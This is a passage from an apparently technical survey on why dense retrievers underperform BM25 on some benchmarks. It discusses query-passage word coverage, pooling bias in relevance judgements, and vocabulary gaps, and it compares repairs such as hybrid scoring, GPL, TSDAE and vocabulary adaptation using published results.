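| Test questions | BM25 | DPR trained on the same dataset | DPR trained on all datasets except SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1% | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| TriviaQA | 66.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% |
| WebQuestions | 55.0% | 73.2% | 75.0% |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9% | 79.8% | 89.1% |
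| SQuAD | 68.8% | 63.2% | 51.6% |

Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture two reasons: questions and passages overlap heavily, and SQuAD's questions come from only about 500 Wikipedia articles, which makes them a very uneven training set.

The second reason can't explain the last column, because that model never trained on SQuAD. It trails BM25 by 17 points even though it searches the same Wikipedia passages as in the other tests, so something about the questions must be responsible. High coverage is a plausible cause.

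But DPR scores unusually low on SQuAD, while BM25 does about as well there as on TriviaQA and CuratedTREC, where DPR easily beats it. Annotators who have to write questions about a given paragraph may ask about small details that few people would search for, and DPR's passage vectors may leave those details out. The scores don't show how much each explanation contributes.

Language models also tend to borrow a passage's words when they write test questions from it, as FormBench showed. Some benchmark builders now try to prevent this. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) generated questions about 200 Wikipedia articles and rejected any that shared four consecutive words with the answer text or had a ROUGE-L score above 0.35. A model then paraphrased the remaining questions, and each paraphrase had to pass the same two checks.

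ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and combines that sequence's share of the question with its share of the answer text. If all ten words of a question occur in order, but scattered, in a 100-word passage, the shares are 1 and 0.1, and the combined score is 2 × 1 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.18. The question would pass both checks with a coverage of 1. Such filters stop copied phrases but can let through the rare single words that help BM25 most.

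BM25 ranked the right passage first for 36.3 percent of questions in the finished set, but for only 22.7 percent in a second set of real readers' questions about scientific papers. The difference might come from words that questions in the finished set still copy from their passages, but the second set also has many more documents to search.

Relevance labels taken from citations also create high coverage. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that a court's citing paragraph often repeats the paragraph it cites, while lawyers rarely search by pasting in quotations.

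### Results that nobody judged

A test set can also favour word matching through its labels, even if its questions are natural. Annotators can't read millions of passages for every query, so they judge a pool of candidates that existing retrievers found. The scoring then treats every passage outside the pool as irrelevant.

If BM25 selected the pool, nearly every passage in it shares at least one word with the query. Suppose a dense retriever returns the passage about myalgia and atorvastatin for the query "statin muscle pain". That passage is relevant, but the dense retriever gets no credit for it because BM25 would never have put it in the pool. The labelled passages will also have higher coverage than the relevant passages as a whole.

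Thakur and colleagues found that many of the datasets in BEIR have this bias. The candidates for BioASQ came from word matching, as did most of those for Signal-1M, a set of tweets. To measure the effect on TREC-COVID's coronavirus questions, they counted how many of each system's top ten results had no judgement. They then judged 980 missing query-document pairs without knowing which system had retrieved them.

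| System | Top-ten results without a judgement | Original nDCG@10 | After new judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| ANCE | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| DPR | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |
| ColBERT | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
| BM25 plus re-ranker | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |

ANCE goes from tying with BM25 to leading it by 6.7 points on a collection full of medical terms. In this case, the labels had completely hidden a dense retriever's advantage on specialist text.

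Some models still trail BM25 after the correction, TAS-B by 11 points and DPR by 22. TAS-B had more than twice as many unjudged results as ANCE but gained slightly less from the correction, so more of its unjudged results must have been irrelevant or low in the ranking. The check covers only one dataset. Thakur and colleagues did not rejudge BioASQ, where TAS-B is eight points behind BM25.

Older test collections can still be fair to neural models if the pool was large enough. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, examined TREC-8, a collection of about 525,000 news and government documents from 1999. Its pool combined the top 100 results from 71 systems. Some results came from people who searched by hand and reworded their queries, and they found many relevant documents that automatic systems had missed.

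Voorhees and colleagues ran three neural systems and two versions of BM25 on the collection. They pooled these results with some unjudged results from 1999, which left 3,842 new documents to judge. Only 158, or about 4 percent, were relevant. Adding these judgements hardly changed the ranking of all 134 sets of results, with a Kendall's tau above 0.99. The dense retriever scored below BM25 both before and after the additions, so missing labels can't explain its lower score on this collection.

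The number of judgements probably explains much of the contrast. TREC-8 has about 1,700 judged documents per query, while Touché has about 45, taken from the top five results of 12 systems. At least half of the documents that later retrievers returned for Touché had no judgement. A shallow pool also depends more on which systems supply it. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) reports that neural models tend to find more relevant documents near the top of the ranking than traditional models do.

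Missing labels also affect BM25, though. On Touché, new judgements helped BM25 almost as much as they helped TAS-B. The effect on the comparison depends on the difference between those gains, not on the number of unjudged results.

Labels can also be incomplete because the same fact appears in several passages and the test accepts only one of them. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) built tests on financial reports, patents and US law that accept every passage found to contain the needed fact. In the financial reports, 63 percent of facts appeared in more than one passage, against 1.4 percent in a Wikipedia collection. The table shows how much of the information needed for an answer each retriever found in its top ten:

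| Collection | BM25 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|
| Financial reports | 59.9% | 67.7% |
| Patents | 76.4% | 82.0% |
| US law | 49.1% | 61.2% |
| Wikipedia | 64.6% | 92.8% |

The dense model wins on all four collections, though by much less on the specialist ones. But Cho and Lee used this same OpenAI model to find the alternative passages, and a language model then checked them. A passage that the OpenAI model did not score as similar could never become an accepted answer. This may favour the dense model, which is the reverse of the problem with the BM25 pool.

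### When specialists really do use the exact words

High coverage isn't always a flaw in the test. A pharmacist looking up a product code or a lawyer looking up an article number already knows the exact term and expects the document to contain it. Removing such queries would make the test less realistic.

*BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) makes this argument about searches of company documents, where questions often contain precise names and terms. After the questions were reworded, BM25 still scored 63.9 percent, and a dense retriever scored 51.8 percent. In a second run, the scores were 60.1 and 49.9 percent. The rewording may have kept the names and codes, in which case it tested phrasing more than coverage. The test also included documents that resemble the right answer but contain wrong facts, and these are especially likely to mislead a dense retriever.

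The study of Bengali farming advice seems to contradict the simple rule that high coverage favours BM25. Reza and colleagues tested several retrievers on 2,882 entries drawn from official publications. Some questions describe a problem in a farmer's everyday language. Others ask about safety, such as pesticide doses, and use formal names and product codes. A third group asks about recorded facts, such as which diseases affect a crop. The table gives recall at 10.

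| Questions | BM25 | Dense (Gemini) | ColBERT-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' language (300) | 0.523 | 0.093 | 0.210 |
| Safety (200) | 0.539 | 0.970 | 0.675 |
| Recorded facts (400) | 0.478 | 0.489 | 0.600 |
| All 900 | 0.506 | 0.464 | 0.487 |

The safety questions share more words with their entries than the farmers' questions do. Yet the dense retriever beats BM25 by 43 points on the safety questions and trails it by 43 points on the farmers' questions. BM25 scores about the same on both.

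A farmer may describe yellow leaves when the correct entry names a disease. Only 3.5 percent of the specific terms in the correct entries, such as names of crops, diseases and chemicals, appear word for word in the farmers' questions. Dense retrieval was supposed to handle tasks like connecting a symptom with a disease. The result suggests that a dense retriever can fail to match questions with passages that use different words when the subject is far from its training data, probably because few training examples connected those symptoms with those diseases.

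The Bengali language doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. If it were, the dense retriever's overall score should have risen when Reza and colleagues translated both the questions and the entries into English. Instead it fell slightly, from 0.464 to 0.442. They don't report the English scores by question type, so the farmers' questions could still have become easier.

BM25's steady scores are harder to interpret. This version matched pairs of neighbouring characters as well as whole words, so it could also match different forms of the same word, or unrelated words with similar spellings. That may have helped with the farmers' questions and added noise to the safety questions. An ordinary BM25 that matched only whole words might show a much larger difference between the two groups.

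The overlap figures also don't show whether coverage was low. Reza and colleagues measured unweighted Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It averaged 0.055 for safety questions and 0.034 for farmers' questions, and they read such low values as a sign of a nearly universal vocabulary gap. But if a question has ten distinct words and an entry has 150, including all ten, the similarity is only 10/150, or 0.067, even though coverage is 1.

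### How coverage and unfamiliar vocabulary combine

Coverage and the vocabulary gap between training and target data together give a rough idea of which retriever is likely to do better. The table summarises the evidence so far, but the placement of some datasets is a judgement because nobody has measured both quantities for every dataset.

| | Words familiar from training | Words rare in training |
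|---|---|---|
| **High coverage** | Either can win (Quora, SQuAD) | BM25 (BioASQ, FormBench as first written) |
| **Low coverage** | Dense retriever (FiQA) | Uncertain, and both may do badly (farmers' questions, FormBench after rewording) |

When coverage is high and the words are familiar, both methods have what they need, so other differences decide the result.

The queries for the Arabic poems are in modern Arabic, but some of the poems are more than a thousand years old. Among queries with equal coverage and length, the dense models did worse on older poems. Their odds of success rose by about 31 percent with each step towards the present across four broad periods, while BM25 showed no clear trend. This fits the idea that unfamiliar vocabulary hurts a dense model even when coverage stays the same, although the researchers call the result exploratory because it comes from one collection.

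The safety questions don't fit the table. They combine specialist terms with wording close to the documents, so BM25 should have won, but the dense retriever found the right entry 97 percent of the time. Gemini's training data isn't public, but it may well have included many pesticide names and crop varieties.

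## Which repairs close the gap, and what do they show about its cause?

Repairing a retriever is another way to test the vocabulary explanation. If a dense retriever does badly because the words in the target text are new to it, training it on text with those words should help, and help most where the vocabulary gap is widest. But nearly every repair changes several things at once, so it is rarely clear which change improved the score.

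### Adding BM25 to the score

The simplest repair is hybrid retrieval, which combines neural scores with BM25 scores. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *The LaPraDoR*, multiply the two:

score(q, d) = cosine similarity(q, d) × BM25(q, d)

LaPraDoR is a dense retriever that starts from DistilBERT. It was pretrained on web pages to match one sentence of a passage to the rest of that passage, then trained on MS MARCO labels.

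If BM25 gives a passage a score of zero, the product is also zero, however similar the vectors are. This rule can't retrieve the passage about myalgia and atorvastatin for the query "statin muscle pain". Xu and colleagues also set BM25's score to zero for every passage outside its top 1,000, so in practice the method reorders a BM25 shortlist. BM25 also strongly influences the order within the shortlist. In the earlier statin example, passage A scored 6.33 and passage B scored 2.80, so B would need a cosine similarity about 2.3 times as high as A's to overtake it.

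These are some of the nDCG@10 scores:

| Dataset | BM25 | Dense | Dense × BM25 | Gain over dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.656 | 0.492 | 0.779 | +0.287 |
| BioASQ | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.511 | +0.203 |
| HotpotQA | 0.603 | 0.495 | 0.666 | +0.171 |
| Touché | 0.367 | 0.182 | 0.333 | +0.151 |
| SciFact | 0.665 | 0.599 | 0.687 | +0.088 |
| FiQA | 0.236 | 0.314 | 0.343 | +0.029 |
| NFCorpus | 0.325 | 0.335 | 0.347 | +0.012 |
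| Natural Questions | 0.329 | 0.473 | 0.479 | +0.006 |
| Average of 18 | 0.423 | 0.396 | 0.485 | +0.089 |

BioASQ and SciFact, which have high coverage, gain much more than FiQA, which has lower coverage. This fits the coverage explanation, but a simpler reading is that adding BM25 helps where BM25 is better than the dense model, whatever the reason. The five datasets that gained most (the first four in the table and FEVER) are also the five on which BM25 was furthest ahead.

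Touché gains 15 points although its words are mostly ordinary, while NFCorpus, a biomedical collection whose vocabulary is very unlike MS MARCO's, gains about one. So the size of the gain is a poor measure of how much unfamiliar words hurt the dense model. The same is true of gains from lexical enrichment and SPAR, which add word information to the vector itself.

Hybrids can also make retrieval worse. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) combined BM25 with a small dense model of 22 million parameters. Each passage scored 0.7 / (60 + its dense rank) + 0.3 / (60 + its BM25 rank).

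| Dataset | BM25 | Dense | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.544 | 0.640 | 0.651 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.555 | 0.784 | 0.803 |
| FiQA | 0.263 | 0.545 | 0.512 |
| Natural Questions | 0.583 | 0.888 | 0.833 |

BM25 scored below the dense model on all four collections, yet adding it still helped on the two scientific ones. It must have ranked some relevant passages well that the dense model ranked badly. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the gain to specialist terms such as drug names and clinical codes. But they also blame specialist vocabulary for BM25's poor score on FiQA, so the presence of such vocabulary alone doesn't predict whether BM25 will help.

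The improvements are small, and TREC-COVID has only 50 queries. Zerhoudi and colleagues didn't tune the weights, and they used reduced versions of every collection except SciFact. Their BM25 was also weak, scoring 0.544 on SciFact against 0.665 in BEIR, so a better implementation might have helped more.

### Training on the target's own text

Another kind of repair leaves the scoring method alone and gives the encoder text from the target. The best-known version is GPL (generative pseudo labelling), which Wang, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *GPL*, designed for collections that have no labelled queries. It works as follows:

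1. A language model trained on MS MARCO reads passages from the target and writes several queries for each.
2. Existing dense retrievers search the target for other passages that resemble an answer, to use as negatives.
3. A cross-encoder, also trained on MS MARCO, scores the original passage and a negative for the same query. The difference between the two scores is the margin δ.
4. Training adjusts the dense retriever to reproduce that margin.

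The loss is the average of (q · p⁺ − q · p⁻ − δ)², where q, p⁺ and p⁻ are the vectors of the query, the original passage and the negative.

For one FiQA passage, the language model wrote the query "what is futures contract". The cross-encoder scored that passage 10.3, a passage that only mentions such contracts 2.0, and another that also defines them 8.2. GPL therefore trains the retriever to score the original passage 8.3 points above the one that only mentions the contracts, but only 2.1 points above the other definition. An older method, QGen, would treat both of those passages as equally wrong.

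Wang and colleagues compared GPL with several kinds of pretraining on six specialised datasets. The table shows results for four of the datasets and the average over all six. The comparison uses a version of BioASQ cut to a million passages and leaves out TREC-COVID documents without abstracts.

| Training | FiQA | SciFact | BioASQ | TREC-COVID | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BM25) | 0.239 | 0.661 | 0.707 | 0.601 | 0.485 |
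| MS MARCO labels only | 0.267 | 0.571 | 0.529 | 0.661 | 0.452 |
| TSDAE on MS MARCO text, then labels | 0.267 | 0.555 | 0.514 | 0.656 | 0.444 |
| Word prediction on target text, then labels | 0.302 | 0.600 | 0.513 | 0.695 | 0.467 |
| TSDAE on target text, then labels | 0.293 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.761 | 0.492 |
| QGen | 0.287 | 0.638 | 0.565 | 0.724 | 0.488 |
| GPL | 0.328 | 0.664 | 0.610 | 0.726 | 0.515 |
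| TSDAE on target text, then GPL | 0.344 | 0.689 | 0.616 | 0.746 | 0.529 |

GPL raises the average by 6.3 points and moves the dense retriever past BM25. The retriever never trains on real queries from the target, and the query generator was trained on MS MARCO. The baseline was also trained on a cross-encoder's margins. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the target's text, though this includes its topics and passage lengths as well as its words.

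TSDAE provides a cleaner comparison because it uses no queries. It deletes 60 percent of a passage's words, encodes the rest as one vector, and trains a decoder to rebuild the whole passage from that vector. This extra training helped only on target text, where it raised the average by 4.0 points; on MS MARCO text, it lowered the average by 0.8.

The training method matters too. Training on the same target text with ordinary word prediction, as BERT was trained, raised scores by only 1.5 points on average and lowered the BioASQ score by 1.6. Three other pretraining methods did slightly worse than no extra pretraining. An encoder can therefore process a field's words many times without producing passage vectors that are more useful for search. This fits the evidence that training determines which words a vector retains information about.

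GPL's gains may depend less on rare words than the averages suggest. On Robust04, a news collection, training on a sample of 50,000 passages gave a score of 0.425, while training on all 528,000 gave 0.413. The sample must lack many of the collection's rarest words, but training without them did not lower the score. Robust04 is a mild test, though, because its vocabulary is quite close to MS MARCO's.

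Wang and colleagues also made the query generator so random that its queries had almost nothing to do with the passages. One contained the strings "haaq" and "asfrhnta". GPL still gained about three points on FiQA, so the cross-encoder's scores for target passages must be useful even when the queries are nearly meaningless.

Applying GPL to TAS-B raised its average score across all 18 BEIR datasets from 0.413 to 0.459. More than half of the gain came from three datasets: TREC-COVID (21.5 points), ArguAna (12.3) and Touché (9.3). TAS-B's known bias towards short documents hurts it on TREC-COVID and Touché, and the task in ArguAna is to find counterarguments. Training on longer passages from the target collection could correct a length bias without teaching the model any new words.

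GPL closes only part of the gap on BioASQ. In the smaller version of the collection, the dense retriever trailed BM25 by 17.8 points, and GPL recovers 8.1 of them. Some of the remaining gap may come from BioASQ's labels, which are biased towards word matching.

### Filling the vocabulary and frequency gaps separately

Iida and Okazaki ran the most direct test, measuring the stages of their SPLADE adaptation separately. They chose the five BEIR datasets whose vocabulary is least similar to MS MARCO's, with weighted Jaccard similarities between 0.273 and 0.327, compared with 0.523 for Natural Questions, the most similar dataset.

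The new words were the most frequent ones in a tokeniser built from biomedical or scientific abstracts. They more than doubled BERT's vocabulary, to 71,694 entries for biomedicine and 62,783 for science. Each new word's vector started as the average of its old pieces' vectors. The extra pretraining used the same abstracts and came before SPLADE's usual training on MS MARCO. The idf weights from the target, calculated here as ln(N/n), were applied only at search time.

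| Version of SPLADE | Three biomedical sets | Two scientific sets | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.489 | 0.423 | 0.462 |
| New words only | 0.493 | 0.416 | 0.462 |
| Training on abstracts only | 0.509 | 0.426 | 0.476 |
| Both | 0.528 | 0.426 | 0.491 |
| Both, with target word frequencies | 0.539 | 0.435 | 0.497 |

(The group averages in the fourth row imply 0.487 for all five datasets, so the printed 0.491 may be a slip.)

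Adding the words to the vocabulary without more pretraining has no effect on average. "Phytate", a compound in seeds and grains, may become one token instead of several pieces, but its starting vector contains nothing the pieces lacked, and MS MARCO has few examples of the word to learn from. Training on the abstracts helps even with the old vocabulary, and on the biomedical sets it helps more with the new one. So splitting words into pieces seems to hurt accuracy on those sets, but a model needs enough text to learn from before it can benefit from whole words.

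Weighting words by their frequency in the target text adds 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on which average for the fourth row is correct. This step is the easiest to interpret because it leaves the neural model unchanged. The small gain suggests that outdated frequencies are a small part of SPLADE's problem. However, Iida and Okazaki didn't report results for the frequency weights without the other changes, and the weights might help an unadapted model more.

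In their example, the query is "Phytates for the Treatment of Cancer". The unchanged SPLADE returns a document about phytochemicals, a different group of plant compounds, while the adapted version returns one about phytate. The vocabulary explanation predicts this kind of failure, since "phytate" is among the rarest 2 percent of words in MS MARCO by document frequency.

Labelled examples also helped more after the adaptation. When Iida and Okazaki trained both versions on labelled pairs from NFCorpus, the unchanged SPLADE's score rose only from 0.336 to 0.339, while the adapted version's rose from 0.353 to 0.377. A model may need to learn a field's words before it can learn much from its relevance labels, though this result comes from only one dataset.

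These results may not carry over to dense retrievers. SPLADE already beat BM25 on average before the adaptation, 0.462 to 0.451, so there was no overall gap to close. More than half of the total improvement also came from TREC-COVID.

Iida and Okazaki also adapted a dense retriever, using word frequencies in the target text to weight the token vectors when averaging them. Excluding TREC-COVID, where the dense retriever was already well ahead of BM25, the averages are 0.348 for the original model, 0.384 after their adaptation, 0.390 after GPL and 0.418 for BM25. Each repair closes roughly half of the gap. On BioASQ, the dense retriever remains about ten points behind BM25 after either repair.

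### Training on questions from the target

Training on questions and answers from the target is a much stronger repair. Venugopal and colleagues tuned several models on 44,413 FormBench questions about patents not used in the test questions. Each training example contained a question, its correct passage and a wrong passage that had many of the same materials and processes.

| Model | Structured, before | Structured, after | Random, before | Random, after |
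|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic Embed v1.5 | 0.148 | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.436 |
| GTE-large v1.5 | 0.206 | 0.356 | 0.242 | 0.431 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.232 | 0.409 | 0.265 | 0.484 |
| BM25 | 0.375 | | 0.467 | |

Tuning greatly improved all three models, but only Qwen3 passed BM25. Tuning also raised the score of PaECTER, an encoder already pretrained on patents, from 0.133 to 0.234 on the structured collection, about the same as Qwen3's score before tuning.

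The training examples contain the chemical vocabulary the models may have lacked, but they also come from the same question writer as the test, and their wrong passages give the models practice at telling similar formulations apart. On EntityQuestions, training on birthplace questions almost tripled DPR's accuracy on new names, so examples of the right kind can help a great deal even without containing the names in the test.

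Tuning raised scores only slightly on questions about chemistry papers, from 0.820 to 0.829 for Qwen3 and from 0.783 to 0.795 for Nomic. These small gains suggest that tuning didn't mainly teach the models what chemical words mean, since that would probably have helped more here. However, the models had less room to improve on this test, and papers may use different terms from patents.

Exact word matching can't account for most of what tuning added. The questions borrow words from their passages, so the tuned models could also have learned to match words more exactly, as BM25 does. But rewording the questions lowered BM25's score by 77 percent and Qwen3's by only 48 percent, both with and without tuning. Tuned Qwen3 therefore scored about 1.75 times as high as the untuned model both before and after the rewording.

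### Larger models and broader training

Making the model larger adds no words to its training text, so it is a useful comparison. Ni, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers*, built GTR, a dense retriever, in four sizes. All four used the same word pieces and produced vectors of 768 numbers. They trained first on two billion question-answer pairs from online forums and similar sites, then on labelled search data. These are the average scores on the 18 BEIR datasets:

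| Parameters | Forum pairs only | MS MARCO only | Forum pairs, then MS MARCO | Forum pairs, then Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 0.295 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.360 |
| 335 million | 0.315 | 0.412 | 0.445 | 0.379 |
| 1.24 billion | 0.315 | 0.433 | 0.453 | 0.407 |
| 4.8 billion | 0.332 | 0.430 | 0.458 | |

When trained on forum pairs and MS MARCO, the largest model scores 4.2 points more than the smallest and beats BM25's average of 0.423. All the models produce vectors of the same length, so a larger encoder must use them better.

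Training data has at least as large an effect. Training the 335-million-parameter model on MS MARCO instead of Natural Questions adds 6.6 points, enough to beat a model almost four times its size trained on Natural Questions. Forum pairs add 2.0 to 3.3 points at every size.

More labelled queries don't always help, even though they contain more words. After training on the forum pairs, the three larger models did slightly better on BEIR with a tenth of MS MARCO's training queries than with all of them. Without the forum pairs, the 1.24-billion-parameter model did 1.5 points worse with a tenth than with all of them. This may be because the forum pairs already supplied most of the useful variety, whether in vocabulary or in kinds of question.

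Increasing model size helps much more on some specialist collections than on others. From the smallest GTR model to the largest, the score on FiQA rises from 0.349 to 0.467, almost twice BM25's 0.236. The score on BioASQ rises only from 0.271 to 0.324, still 14 points below BM25. FiQA's passages come from a StackExchange forum about investment, so they resemble the forum text GTR was trained on much more than biomedical abstracts do. A larger model may be better at applying what its training covered without making up for what the training lacked.

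*Scaling Sparse and Dense Retrieval in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2025) also supports an effect of size. It trained models of one, three and eight billion parameters on MS MARCO alone. With contrastive training, BEIR scores rose with size for both dense and learned sparse retrievers. Training with an added teacher model transferred less well at the larger sizes, so the benefit of size depends on the training method. The sparse retrievers beat the dense ones, especially on BEIR. All of them used the same labelled data, so the vocabulary of the labels can't explain the difference on BEIR, and keeping a separate weight for each word evidently helps a model transfer.

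A small model can also do well if its training is broad enough. *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) cites BERT-sized models that reached the best BEIR scores of their time after training on large numbers of text pairs, and a seven-billion-parameter model that did very well after training only on MS MARCO. In Velev and Spitz's 2026 comparison, GTE-large, with 434 million parameters, beat Qwen3-Embedding, with 600 million, and came within three points of the far larger NV-Embed-v2 on BEIR. Parameter count alone doesn't determine the ranking, but these models differ in both training data and design.

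### Do the gains follow the vocabulary gap?

If a repair works by making up for unfamiliar words, its gains should be largest on the datasets least similar to MS MARCO. None of these papers compares repairs this way, but their scores can be used to do so for the 15 BEIR datasets whose similarity Iida and Okazaki calculated. In the table below, a positive correlation means larger gains on datasets less similar to MS MARCO.

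| Repair | What it changes besides vocabulary | Rank correlation between gain and vocabulary gap |
|---|---|---|
| TSDAE on target text | Topics, passage lengths, practice at storing a passage's words | 0.50 |
| GPL | Topics, passage lengths, generated queries, cross-encoder scores | 0.42 |
| Multiplying by BM25 | Weight of exact matches, word frequencies, treatment of length | 0.26 |
| Enlarging GTR from 110 million to 4.8 billion parameters | Capacity of the encoder | −0.36 |

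The vocabulary explanation predicts this order. The two repairs that supply target text help more where the gap is wider, while enlarging the model, which supplies none, tends to help more where the gap is narrower. But with only 15 datasets, a correlation weaker than about 0.52 could plausibly be due to chance, and all of these are weaker. There are also large exceptions. TSDAE raised the score on HotpotQA by 8.4 points and lowered it on FEVER by 12.5, although both consist of Wikipedia text.

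Even a stronger correlation wouldn't separate the effect of unfamiliar words from that of unfamiliar topics, because text from the target field contains both. Iida and Okazaki's separate vocabulary step comes closest to changing the words alone, and it worked only when combined with more text from the field.
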